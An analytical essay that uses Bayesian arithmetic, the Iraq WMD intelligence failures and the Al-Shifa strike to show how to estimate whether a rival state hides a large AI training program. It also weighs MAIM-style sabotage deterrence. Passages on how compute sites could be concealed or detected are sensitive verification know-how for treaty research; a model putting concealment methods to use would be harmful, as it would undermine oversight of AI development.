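If a search would probably have found a program, finding nothing must make a program less likely. The likelihood ratio for an empty result is the chance of finding nothing if there is a program, divided by the chance of finding nothing if there isn't. If the search never raises a false alarm, the second chance is 1, so the rule becomes:

**odds after finding nothing = odds before × (1 − chance of finding a program that exists)**

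Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a program at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, and runs a search with a 70 percent chance of finding a program if one exists. If the search finds nothing, the odds fall to 0.3 to 1, a probability of about 23 percent. The table gives the results for other searches and for an assessor who starts nearly sure.

| Chance that the search would find a program | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
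|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 30% | 41% | 86% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 70% | 23% | 73% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

Failing to find a program barely changes either opinion if the search had only a 10 percent chance of finding one. Someone who was 90 percent sure a program existed can reasonably still think it more likely than not after a fairly good search has failed, but finding nothing can never make a program more likely.

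If a rival is good at hiding things, the assessor should lower the estimated chance that a search would find a hidden site, perhaps from 70 percent to 20. Finding nothing then lowers the estimated probability that the site exists from 50 percent to 44 percent, instead of to 23. Even if concealment were perfect, finding nothing would leave that probability at 50 percent, not raise it.

The CIA memo about fruitless searches is tempting because it is partly right. Suppose that before a search there is a 50 percent chance of no program, a 25 percent chance of a poorly hidden one and a 25 percent chance of a well-hidden one. Suppose also that the search would find a poorly hidden program 90 percent of the time and a well-hidden one 10 percent of the time.

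| | Before the search | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 50% | 67% |
| Poorly hidden program | 25% | 3% |
| Well-hidden program | 25% | 30% |

The chance that a program exists has fallen from 50 percent to 33 percent. The chance that there is a well-hidden program has risen slightly, and any program that exists is now very likely to be well hidden. An analyst who assumes that a program exists will notice only that it is more likely to be well hidden.

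Several weak searches can add up to a strong one if they fail for unrelated reasons. Ten independent searches, each with a 10 percent chance of success, would together find a program 65 percent of the time. If all ten rely on satellites and the program is underground, the other nine add almost nothing to the first.

### What should have turned up in Iraq

Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, liked to say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and real cases support this. For years the West did not know that the Soviet Union, and then Russia, had continued a banned biological program, and it also missed Albania's chemical weapons. Whether a lack of evidence matters depends on what one would expect to see if a program existed, and Jervis thinks analysts should have worked this out for Iraq.

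If Iraq was building centrifuges, it needed many parts besides rotors, but the agencies had no evidence that it was looking for them. Trucks that made germs for weapons should have had safety equipment, and nobody had reported any. The agencies also questioned relevant Iraqi scientists around the world, with negative results. Some of the scientists could have been lying, or a separate network they knew nothing about could have been running the programs. Jervis complains that analysts never made these arguments openly, so nobody could judge how plausible they were.

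Negative results also tended to get lost. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers around the world to look for information about Iraqi weapons programs. Officers were unlikely to report that a well-placed source had seen nothing, and analysts seem not to have passed on any such reports they received. Nobody thought it worth noting that the larger effort had produced little. When the Senate Intelligence Committee later asked for the negative evidence, the agencies had no simple way to retrieve it from their files.

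British intelligence had been more careful during the Second World War. After early reports of a new German weapon, it questioned other agents in neutral terms that didn't reveal what it suspected. An office that searches for hidden AI computing could do the same. It could also log each search that found nothing, along with that search's estimated chance of success.

### Was the wrong answer the reasonable one?

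Jervis does not think that better reasoning would have led analysts to the truth. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had strong reasons to want more, and had the money, technicians and suppliers to make them. Analysts could see no other reason for it to obstruct inspectors. As far as is known, every other country's intelligence service also believed that Iraq had active programs, even in countries whose governments opposed the war. The true story, in which scientists were frightened and a dictator's bluff provoked an invasion, would have sounded absurd.

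Jervis thinks a responsible estimate in 2002 would have been that Iraq probably had active programs and a small chemical stockpile. Analysts would have acknowledged how much of this judgment came from Iraq's past behavior instead of recent evidence. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough for a civil suit but not for a criminal conviction. In his view, analysts could not responsibly have concluded that the programs had ended.

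The WMD Commission agreed that the suspicion was reasonable, and that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop. But it thought the agencies could have come much closer to the truth, because they could have discovered how weak their main evidence was. Its disagreement with Jervis is partly one of degree, since he also wanted much less certainty. The Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of his book, says the real failure was the certainty of the estimate rather than its content.

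A more serious objection is that Jervis compares the agencies' broad suspicion with one specific true story. Analysts only had to give some probability to the idea that Iraq had no weapons and was behaving badly for some reason, without guessing which. Ten possible reasons, each with a 3 percent chance of being the true one, would add up to a 30 percent chance. Iraq's declarations and Kamel's testimony also supported the claim that Iraq had no weapons, whatever its motive for behaving badly.

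The agreement of foreign intelligence services is not very strong support either, because they all knew the same history of Iraqi lies and some shared sources, including Curveball.

Jervis's argument is also stronger for October 2002 than for March 2003. An analyst who was 80 percent sure in October, and who thought four months of inspections had a 60 percent chance of finding something if it was there, should have been about 62 percent sure after they found nothing. Jervis finds the lack of any reassessment striking, since the inspectors had found nothing at a supposedly key biological site and had seen Iraq using the disputed aluminum tubes in rockets. He suspects that analysts stopped looking hard at the evidence once they understood that their governments were committed to war.

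### Beijing Military City

Joe Webster makes a similar argument about AI in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. He suggests that a huge construction site southwest of Beijing could hide a data center for building AGI. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and was giving a personal opinion.

The site is real and covers about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the area of the Pentagon. According to AsiaNews (2025), large-scale construction began in mid-2024, and military experts think the deep holes are for bunkers to protect China's military leaders in a war, including a nuclear one. Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* relays a Financial Times report of about 100 cranes, tunnels between underground structures, closed hiking trails, and signs banning drones and photography.

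Webster argues that a military command center would give China an excuse for heavy security, that the site has plenty of room, and that a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. These points show that the site could hold a data center, but a wartime bunker for a country's leaders would also be large, deep, closed to hikers and guarded. These features are about as likely without an AGI program as with one, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

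The starting probability for any one site should also be low. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China is hiding a large AI program at one of 50 secure sites. The average site then has a 0.2 percent chance of housing it. If its size and tunnels made Beijing Military City five times as likely as the average site, its chance would still be only 1 percent.

Webster found no public sign of large-scale AI computing there in what he calls a "preliminary, non-specialist review", and he adds that China would of course try to conceal any evidence. Both statements are fair. A quick look by a non-specialist might have a 10 percent chance of spotting a data center, so finding nothing should lower the 1 percent probability only to 0.9 percent.

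A reader could misuse the second statement. If experts searched well and also found nothing, someone could repeat that China would hide the evidence, and then no search could ever count against the idea. Analysts came to reason this way about Iraq's mobile factories. Webster claims only that the site "may" be cover for an AGI program, which is much weaker than the flat assertions of 2002, but other people could state the claim with more certainty as they repeat it.

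A better search would start by listing what experts should expect to see. At the current ratio of power to computing at Google's Omaha site, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 119 MW. A bunker needs power too, but probably much less, so a very large grid connection would be informative. A missing hot spot would be less informative, because the lake could mask some of the heat. If a thorough search had a 60 percent chance of finding a data center and found none, the 1 percent probability that one exists would fall to 0.4 percent.

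### Secrecy with an ordinary motive

Secrecy alone doesn't show that a data center is part of a hidden program, though an assessor might cite it as evidence. AI companies and their governments have other good reasons to guard data centers. The chips are expensive, and a thief who copied a finished model would get the results of a huge investment for almost nothing.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) urges the United States to design new AI data centers for security from the start, because "security can't be bolted on later". An American data center built this way would look suspicious to a Chinese analyst. Companies also restrict who can use their models. Oppia's *Framing the World* describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic was closing loopholes in its restrictions on the Chinese market.

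*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) lists six underwater data center projects. Three of them do not disclose their processors, even though all three are commercial ventures that advertise themselves. Six projects are too few for a reliable rate, but if half of ordinary sites and 95 percent of hidden programs keep their chips secret, that secrecy has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 in favor of a hidden program.

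Secrecy is more informative when it departs from an owner's habits. If a company publishes the power and location of nine data centers but nothing about a tenth, the omission needs an explanation. The most likely explanation may still be that a customer, such as a bank or the army, asked for confidentiality.

### Large sites that nobody can rule out

Studies of AI agreements generally find that a determined state could hide a fairly large site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state were actively hiding it. They add that a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide, and that researchers have not studied concealment enough to be confident about the range.

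This finding is about how well searches work, so it justifies using a low chance of success in the formula but not raising the probability that such a site exists. An assessor may be unable to rule out a site, but that was also true of Iraqi anthrax in 2003. An assessor who started at 5 percent and ran a search with almost no chance of working should still be at about 5 percent.

Such sites will probably get harder to find as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times a year, which would cut the power needed for a given capacity by three quarters in three years. An assessor who tracks chips as well as power use, as they recommend, has two searches that, if they fail, will probably fail for different reasons.

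*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that a single facility with 20,000 H100s would draw an average of 32 MW, as much as 26,000 homes, which is large enough for satellites to find readily. Splitting the program among smaller sites would make each one harder to see, but the hider would need more of them, so random inspections would be more likely to find one. If a program occupied 5 percent of the buildings that could hold it, 45 random inspections would have a 90 percent chance of finding part of it. If it occupied 1 percent, inspectors would need about 230 inspections for the same chance. These figures assume that inspectors have access and recognize the chips when they see them.

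Underwater sites show how much the timing of a search can matter. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could secretly train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They think the state could supply the necessary 150 to 200 MW by cable and that the sea would cool the chips. Maintenance is the hard part. Meta's training run for a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour, and technicians can't easily reach a sealed underwater capsule to reseat a cable.

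The project would be easiest to detect during construction. Making the capsules takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the heavy power cables. Analysts can watch the shipyards and track these ships. Once the site is running, repair ships might reveal it, but satellites would probably not detect its heat in open water. Listening devices would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km to pick it up, and even then its transformers would sound similar to those of a wind farm or an offshore platform.

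Suppose monitoring has an 80 percent chance of detecting such a site during construction and a 10 percent chance afterward. An assessor who watched the shipyards throughout and saw nothing has considerable evidence that no site was built, while one who began looking after any cables were in place has very little. Old ship tracks and satellite images could recover some of what the second assessor missed.

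Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site possible but unlikely, because a state could hide a data center more easily underground or in an ordinary industrial building. China's existing commercial underwater sites are also small. The one off Shanghai was using 2.3 MW in May 2026, and even its planned 24 MW is less than a sixth of what the secret training run would need.

They also suggest that a state would attract significant suspicion if it refused a treaty clause allowing underwater microphones or survey drones near its coast. It might, but any country with missile submarines would have a strong reason to refuse, even if it had no chips on the seabed.

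## Combining the signs into an estimate someone may act on

After looking at buildings, power records and purchases, an assessor usually has several weak signs and a few searches that found nothing. Officials want a single answer, preferably in a page or two. In 2002, American analysts drew conclusions about Iraq from weak signs and stated them as fact, partly because they counted signs that depended on one another as separate evidence.

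### One informant behind two programs

According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, chemical weapons analysts had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical program. When Curveball's reports of mobile germ factories arrived, the analysts reasoned that a government making and hiding biological weapons was probably making and hiding chemical ones too. One senior analyst said that much of their confidence about chemical weapons came from this.

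The inference was reasonable, but it made the chemical judgment depend on the biological one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iraq is 80 percent likely to have a chemical program if it has a biological one and 30 percent likely if it doesn't. An analyst who is 90 percent sure of the biological program should then be 75 percent sure of the chemical one. If Curveball turns out to be lying and confidence in the biological program drops to 30 percent, confidence in the chemical program should drop to 45 percent, even without new evidence about a chemical plant. A reader who saw the two programs listed as separate findings couldn't tell that doubt about the first should lower confidence in the second.

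The commission used the term "layering" for building one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. The inference from tanker trucks to renewed chemical production was one example. Layering also happened over time. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the October 2002 estimate built on twelve earlier intelligence papers, and its drafters started with language from existing papers. A CIA analyst who worked on missiles and drones said the analysts couldn't argue with the draft because it repeated what they had already published.

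Those papers shared much of their evidence. A later review published by the CIA found that the analysis relied heavily on information from before late 1998. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the agencies had no human sources inside Iraq reporting on its weapons programs after that year. Agreement among twelve papers is much less impressive if they mostly relied on the same old facts.

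The conclusion also affected which new evidence came in. The agencies assumed that Iraq had banned weapons, and they told the officers who ran informants to ask where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, rather than whether it had any. Analysts and officers generally valued informants who described weapons and treated those who denied that there were any as lying or uninformed. Suppose that 20 informants come forward, and 18 say there is no program while two invent one. An office that discards the denials is left with two reports of a program and nothing against it, which is much the same file it would have if the program were real.

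Repetition then made the evidence look stronger to the president. Each morning the president receives a set of short intelligence articles called the President's Daily Brief. The commission found that a steady run of articles on one topic gave the impression of confirmation, even when they all came from the same source. Repetition could also mislead analysts, because CIA reports often didn't show whether a series came from one informant or several.

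### Nineteen days in September

The agencies had never produced a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's banned weapons, and their last thorough joint assessment of those weapons dated from December 2000. The official in charge was told to start work on the estimate by the morning of September 12, 2002. Drafts went out to the agencies on September 23, analysts met for a single day on September 25, and a revised draft followed the next day. On October 1 the agency heads approved the estimate and had it printed.

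The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of its report, collects what the analysts thought of this. One from the Energy Department said the process normally takes four to six months, with several meetings and "a little bit of blood on the floor". Others described particular errors:

- A CIA biological weapons analyst said the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons should have begun with "we assess".
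- The key judgments said Iraq had rebuilt its chemical industry primarily to support weapons production. A CIA chemical weapons analyst said her colleagues didn't believe the "primarily".
- A State Department analyst disagreed with the judgment that Iraq was developing a drone probably meant to spread biological agent. The Air Force had written a dissent on this, but the analyst never joined it and thought the speed of the process was probably why.

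The drafters of the Iraq estimate skipped outside review. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces these estimates, said outside experts would have been an "amen chorus" because nobody held different views. But the Energy Department, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Air Force all dissented from parts of the estimate.

The committee concluded that more time might have fixed some minor inaccuracies, but that haste caused none of the fundamental flaws. Most of the analysts agreed that their main conclusions would have been the same with more time. This is probably right, since the presumption about Iraq was already years old. Still, the words "has" and "primarily" mattered, because they were in the summary and few members of Congress read anything else.

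### How the doubts disappeared

The full estimate contained many caveats, but often where they had little effect. On page 13, after stating twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, it warned that the agencies knew even less about that program than they had before the Gulf War.

The public version left out more. The table compares some of the wording, as the committee reports it.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public version |
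|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological program | "We judge" that every key part is active | Every key part is active |
| Drones | Probably for biological agent; the Air Force disagrees | Most analysts think they are probably for biological agent |
| Aluminum tubes | The Energy Department thinks they are probably not for the nuclear program | "Some" specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
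| Ways to deliver biological agent | Bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, with "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" added |

The official responsible for the public paper had asked its writer to avoid "we" because the paper might appear without a named author. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, Senate staff learned that this was "purely for stylistic reasons". That may be true, but a 1998 public paper on Iraq had expressed doubt with words such as "probably" and "could". Nobody could tell the committee who had added the phrase about the US homeland. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, pointed out that the changes all made Iraq seem more dangerous. Careless editing would normally have made it seem less dangerous in some places.

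*PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (Prados, 2008) argues that the agencies gave in to pressure from the Bush administration. Work on the public paper started in May 2002, four months before Congress asked for an estimate, and a draft existed by July. But both the commission and the Senate committee found no evidence that political pressure changed the analysts' judgments. The early draft shows that officials wanted a public case against Iraq before the agencies had formally assessed the evidence. It doesn't show that anyone told analysts what to conclude, but doubts are likely to be dropped from a paper that begins as a public case.

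The agencies had another reason for not naming the dissenters. If Iraq learned that American nuclear experts believed the tubes were for rockets, it would know that rockets made a credible cover story. Analysts writing about a suspicious data center would have the same reason not to publish its most plausible innocent explanation. They could keep that explanation secret and still publish the probability that their suspicion is correct, which would show the public how uncertain they are without helping the rival.

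Stating a probability might have mattered in 2002. Econlib (2015) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's argument in *Superforecasting* that some members of Congress may have wanted proof beyond a reasonable doubt before supporting an invasion. An estimate that Iraq was 60 or 70 percent likely to be making banned weapons would not have satisfied them.

### One hidden program among 1,000 sites

An example with invented numbers shows how the same mistakes would affect a search for hidden computing. Suppose a rival country has 1,000 large sites that could hold a hidden AI program, and exactly one does. Analysts have a method that flags 90 percent of hidden programs and wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary sites.

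If they check every site, they will flag about 50 ordinary ones and probably the hidden program too. Each flagged site therefore has only a 1.8 percent chance of being the hidden program. An official who hears that the method "catches 90 percent of hidden programs" could easily assume that a flagged site is 90 percent likely to be a hidden program.

The method is still useful because it cuts the list from 1,000 sites to about 51. Analysts could then check those sites with a second and third method. The table assumes that all three methods are equally good and that their mistakes are unrelated.

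| Checks passed | Chance that the real program is still on the list | Ordinary sites still on the list | Chance that a listed site is the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 50 | 1.8% |
| Two | 81% | 2.5 | 24% |
| Three | 73% | 0.1 | 85% |

Three good checks can turn a very weak suspicion into a fairly strong one, though with a 27 percent chance of discarding the real program. But if the first check is for a large, steady power load and the second is for large cooling systems, nearly the same 50 ordinary sites will pass both, and the assessor will still have a list of about 51 sites.

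Layering could spoil the estimate at any stage. Suppose the first office sends its list to a second office under the heading "suspected sites" and leaves out the 1.8 percent. An analyst there takes "suspected" to mean about an even chance, then finds a new, unrelated sign with a likelihood ratio of 4 and concludes that the site is 80 percent likely to be the hidden program. Starting from 1.8 percent, the analyst would have reached 6.7 percent. Both offices did their arithmetic correctly, so the error comes entirely from omitting the original estimate.

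### Three signs with one cause

Now suppose analysts have no flagging method and instead notice three signs at one of the 1,000 sites. The site draws a lot of power at all hours, it has rows of large cooling fans, and its owner has bought many advanced chips. Each sign is four times as likely at a hidden program as at an ordinary site.

If the signs were independent, the assessor could multiply the three ratios to get 64. Odds of 1 to 999 would become 64 to 999, a probability of about 6 percent.

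But all three signs could have the same ordinary cause if the site is an AI data center. Suppose a quarter of the ordinary sites are AI data centers, and every AI data center, hidden or not, shows all three signs while no other site shows any. Each sign then has a ratio of 4, because it appears at every hidden program and at a quarter of ordinary sites. All three together also have a ratio of 4, because they appear at the same sites. About 250 ordinary sites have the full set, so the chance that this one is the hidden program is about 0.4 percent, which makes the 6 percent answer 15 times too high.

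Real signs usually fall in between. To combine them, the assessor should ask how much each sign adds once the earlier ones are known. If the power load has a ratio of 4, the fans might multiply that by 2 for someone who already knows about the load, and the chips might multiply it by another 1.5. The combined ratio would be 12, and the probability about 1.2 percent.

The tanker trucks, guards and scraped soil at Iraq's ammunition depots had the same weakness. A sign from an entirely different source usually adds more than another of the same kind. For the AI site, an account from an engineer who had worked on a secret training run would add more than a fourth heat measurement.

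### Where to start

American analysts never published a prior for Iraq, but they reasoned as if it were around 90 percent. With a prior that high, evidence that means nothing can look like confirmation. If a truck is equally likely to visit a depot whether or not Iraq has a chemical program, an analyst who is 90 percent sure of the program will assume the truck is probably part of the program. The mistake is to then count the truck as evidence that the program exists. After ten such trucks the evidence looks strong, but the probability should still be 90 percent.

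Starting high wasn't necessarily unreasonable. Wolf, in *Absent Weapons Don’t Imply Faulty Intelligence*, points out that if the odds that Iraq had banned weapons were five to one, finding none would hardly show that the estimate was bad, since such estimates should be wrong one time in six. Checking an office that gives such odds requires counting how often it is right over many estimates. Nobody could do this with the October 2002 estimate's main claims, because they stated what Iraq "has" without giving odds.

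In the AI example of 1,000 sites, the assessor assumed that a hidden program existed, which made the estimates much higher. If the chance that the rival had one were only 10 percent, a site flagged by the first method would have a 0.18 percent chance of housing it, instead of 1.8 percent.

A rival that openly pursues advanced AI has the motive and the means for a large program, but it has less need to hide one because it can build its largest data centers, support its companies and advertise for researchers in public. It might still hide part of the effort to protect military uses, conceal smuggled chips or avoid an attack. Nobody has good data on how often states do this. A prior somewhere between 5 and 30 percent for a large hidden program seems easier to defend than one near 90 percent, and an honest assessor would calculate the estimate with more than one prior.

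Suppose that three signs bear on whether the country has a hidden program anywhere, each with a ratio of 4.

| Prior | If the signs are really neutral | If they share one cause | If they are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 17% | 77% |
| 30% | 30% | 63% | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99.8% |

Someone who starts out thinking a program is 5 percent likely will end up thinking it fairly likely if the signs are independent and fairly unlikely if they are not. An analyst who starts at 90 percent ends up nearly certain either way, and so has little reason to find out whether the signs are independent. This may be part of why so few analysts in 2002 checked whether their sources were separate.

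### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Some people want governments to act on estimates like these. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs an AI safety nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

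The paper argues that states have a strong reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival can control the result. A rival that keeps control may be able to dominate everyone else, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger. A state that expects others to try to stop its project has less reason to start. The paper describes responses that escalate from spying to covert interference with training runs, then to open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and finally to physical attacks, which it suggests would probably be unnecessary.

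Much of this depends on knowing which projects are dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to be fairly easy because most AI companies have weak security. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services. In time, AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site was building a dangerous model. They acknowledge that mistakes could happen and warn that "rumors alone can spark fears" that a rival is making a dangerous bid for power.

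*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses an earlier proposal to enforce an international halt to AI development, by airstrike if necessary. The paper identifies a key assumption, that outsiders can watch for some level of progress and intervene in time to prevent what comes after. This assumption is hard to satisfy if the progress comes from better algorithms, which satellites can't see.

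Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the arguments with China as the saboteur and the United States as the target. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of all three. The October 2002 estimate would have been much better if analysts had given each judgment in its chain a probability and multiplied them in the same way.

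Critics object that a state has no clear line to defend. A nuclear strike is a single event, but AI research can speed up gradually, and a state could expand its data centers a little at a time without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney records two replies. One is that vague threats can still deter. Russia, for example, is careful about flying into NATO airspace even though it doesn't know exactly what would get a plane shot down. The other is that a state could begin with small acts of sabotage that show where its limits are, leaving time to negotiate before anything worse.

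Both replies assume that the target knows what it did to provoke the sabotage. The owner of an innocent project would learn from a small attack only that the rival was hostile. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is pessimistic about the whole scheme. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to such criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the useful work is in making the situation more stable. That is a fair answer to people who dislike the threats, but it doesn't make the estimates behind the threats more accurate.

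False alarms also weaken deterrence. If a state attacked every flagged site in the 1,000-site example, a rival with a hidden program would lose about 51 sites and a rival without one would lose about 50, so giving up the program would hardly protect the rival. The threat of attack works only if the rival is reasonably confident that it won't be attacked if it has no hidden program.

Another disadvantage of covert sabotage is that the attacker may never learn that it had misjudged the target. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to disguise many cyberattacks. Suppose a state secretly disrupts a run that it takes for an attempt at superintelligence, and no superintelligence appears. The state may count this as a success even if the company was only training a better shopping assistant, and its analysts could then cite the nonexistent dangerous project in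 their next estimate.

The threat of sabotage would also give companies a reason to hide ordinary data centers, so a hidden data center would be weaker evidence of a dangerous project. But a government that wants superintelligence would have more reason to pursue it in secret, which raises the prior probability of a secret project. Delaney notes that people who favor mutual sabotage might not want AI companies to adopt the strongest security, so that rivals can see more of what they are doing. Few companies are likely to agree, since weaker security would also make their models easier to steal.

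### How sure is sure enough

A government doesn't need to be certain before it acts. It needs to compare the harm of acting on a false alarm with the harm of missing a real program. Call the first harm F, and let M be the harm that acting would prevent if the program were real. Acting is worthwhile if:

**p × M > (1 − p) × F**

Here p is the probability that the program is real. If M is nine times F, a government should act when p is above 10 percent. The table applies this rule to several responses, using invented ratios of M to F.

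| Response | M compared with F | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Take more satellite pictures | 10,000 times | 0.01% |
| Ask the rival privately for an explanation | 200 times | 0.5% |
| Covert sabotage | 9 times | 10% |
| Air strike | Equal | 50% |

With these numbers, a 1.8 percent chance that a site is the hidden program justifies taking more pictures of it and asking the rival government about it, but not sabotage or a missile strike.

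People who think superintelligence could end a country's independence, or humanity, will want a much higher M. A commenter on the Econlib post similarly argued that someone who thought it intolerable for Saddam Hussein to have nuclear weapons would not care much whether the odds were 100 percent or 60 to 70. A higher M does justify acting on lower odds, but a very high M leads to strange results. If M were 99 times F for an air strike, a probability of 1 percent would be enough, and the government should bomb all 51 flagged sites. Fifty mistaken air strikes would do far more than fifty times the harm of one, because they would start a war.

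M should also include only the harm that the attack would prevent. If a strike delays a program by six months and the rival then rebuilds it somewhere harder to find, M may be small. F can be enormous when the rival has nuclear weapons. Either a missed program or a false alarm about China could do more harm than the false alarm about Iraq did.

Another commenter on the same post pointed out that the United States could have waited for more information before invading Iraq. Waiting is most valuable when the next piece of evidence could change the decision and the danger isn't growing quickly. The case for waiting is harder to judge with AI because, although a data center will still be there next month, a training run might finish by then, and its owner could copy the resulting model elsewhere.

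### The medicine factory in Khartoum

The United States has attacked a dual-use site on evidence of this kind. On August 20, 1998, its cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Thirteen days earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The Clinton administration said that soil collected near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. It also linked the factory to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, and to Iraq's chemical weapons program.

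American officials at first said they knew of no medicines made at the factory, but it was one of Sudan's main suppliers of medicine. They also learned only after the strike that a businessman, Salah Idris, had bought it that year. The US government froze Idris's money in American banks, then released it in 1999 after he sued. A chemist working for his lawyers found no EMPTA in samples from the ruins, but samples taken by one side months after an explosion can't settle the matter. The administration never withdrew its accusation, and nobody has publicly proved it.

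The strength of the soil sample as evidence depended at least as much on how often such samples are wrong as on how few ordinary uses EMPTA has. Suppose the chemical would turn up in samples from 90 percent of factories involved with VX, but from only one ordinary medicine factory in 1,000. The likelihood ratio would be 900, and an analyst who began with a 1 percent probability that the factory was involved with VX would raise it to 90 percent. Now suppose there is also a 2 percent chance that an ordinary factory's sample would test positive because someone mislabeled it, took it from the wrong place or misread the test. An ordinary medicine factory would then produce a positive result about 2.1 percent of the time. The ratio would fall to 43, and the analyst would reach only 30 percent.

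A second sample, collected by different people and tested in a different laboratory, would have guarded against most of those mistakes. There was time to get one, because the factory could not be moved. The embassy bombings created a strong political reason to respond quickly, but they didn't make that particular building more urgent. Destroying it killed a watchman and deprived a poor country of much of its supply of medicine. Nobody knows how many people died for lack of that medicine, so it is still hard to say how bad this false alarm was, if it was one.

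The same reasoning applies to any single dramatic piece of evidence about a data center, such as a leaked document describing a secret training run. An assessor would have to consider how often such documents are forged or misunderstood, and how often an honest company would write one. The forged papers about uranium from Niger show that forgery isn't a remote possibility.

### What to put in writing

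In 1964 Sherman Kent, often regarded as the founder of professional intelligence analysis, wrote that an estimate should distinguish certain knowledge from reasoned judgment and show how sure its writers are of each judgment. The October 2002 estimate gave confidence levels for some claims, including "moderate confidence" for the nuclear claim, but the commission found that readers didn't understand what the levels meant. Even rough numbers would be clearer.

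For the AI site with three signs, a sound estimate might contain the following entries. The details are invented.

| Part of the estimate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | At least 100,000 H100-equivalents, concealed from other states in existence or purpose and used mostly for training or AI research |
| Judgment | 95% likely to be an AI data center; about 0.4% likely to be the hidden program, assuming that one of the country's 1,000 large sites is |
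| Signs and innocent explanations | Steady power load, cooling fans and chip purchases; an ordinary commercial AI data center would have all three |
| Shared sources | All three signs follow from the site being an AI data center, so they count as one |
| Dissent | The office that studies data center engineering thinks much of the load is cryptocurrency mining |
| What would change the judgment | Up: a former employee describes secret training. Down: known customers account for most of the computing |

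The estimate should state its target at the top, because readers will otherwise assume their own, and some will read "AI data center" as "AGI project". Each sign should appear next to its innocent explanation, so that someone who reads only one line of the table sees both. A summary with room for only one number should give the 0.4 percent rather than the 95 percent.

Readers of an estimate need to know who dissents and what expertise they have. In 2002, the agencies that knew most about nuclear technology and drones doubted the claims in those areas. The commission also recommended groups whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, and insisted that they not argue only for more alarming conclusions. An AI office could ask such a group to write the best case that a suspicious site is ordinary before the estimate goes to a minister.

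An estimate should also say whether it leans toward the worst case, because someone deciding whether to attack needs to know that. Some analysts in 2002 leaned toward worst-case judgments because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, but they didn't tell their readers. The CIA had been more open in a paper on Iraq's links to al-Qaeda, which it described as a deliberately aggressive attempt to connect the evidence.

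Analysts have to write the last entry, on what would change the judgment, before the new evidence arrives. If they had stated in the October 2002 estimate how far its odds should fall if inspectors searched the suspected sites and found nothing, they would have had a number to revise when Hans Blix reported in March 2003. Officials could still have chosen war, but they would have had to explain why the lower odds were high enough to justify it.
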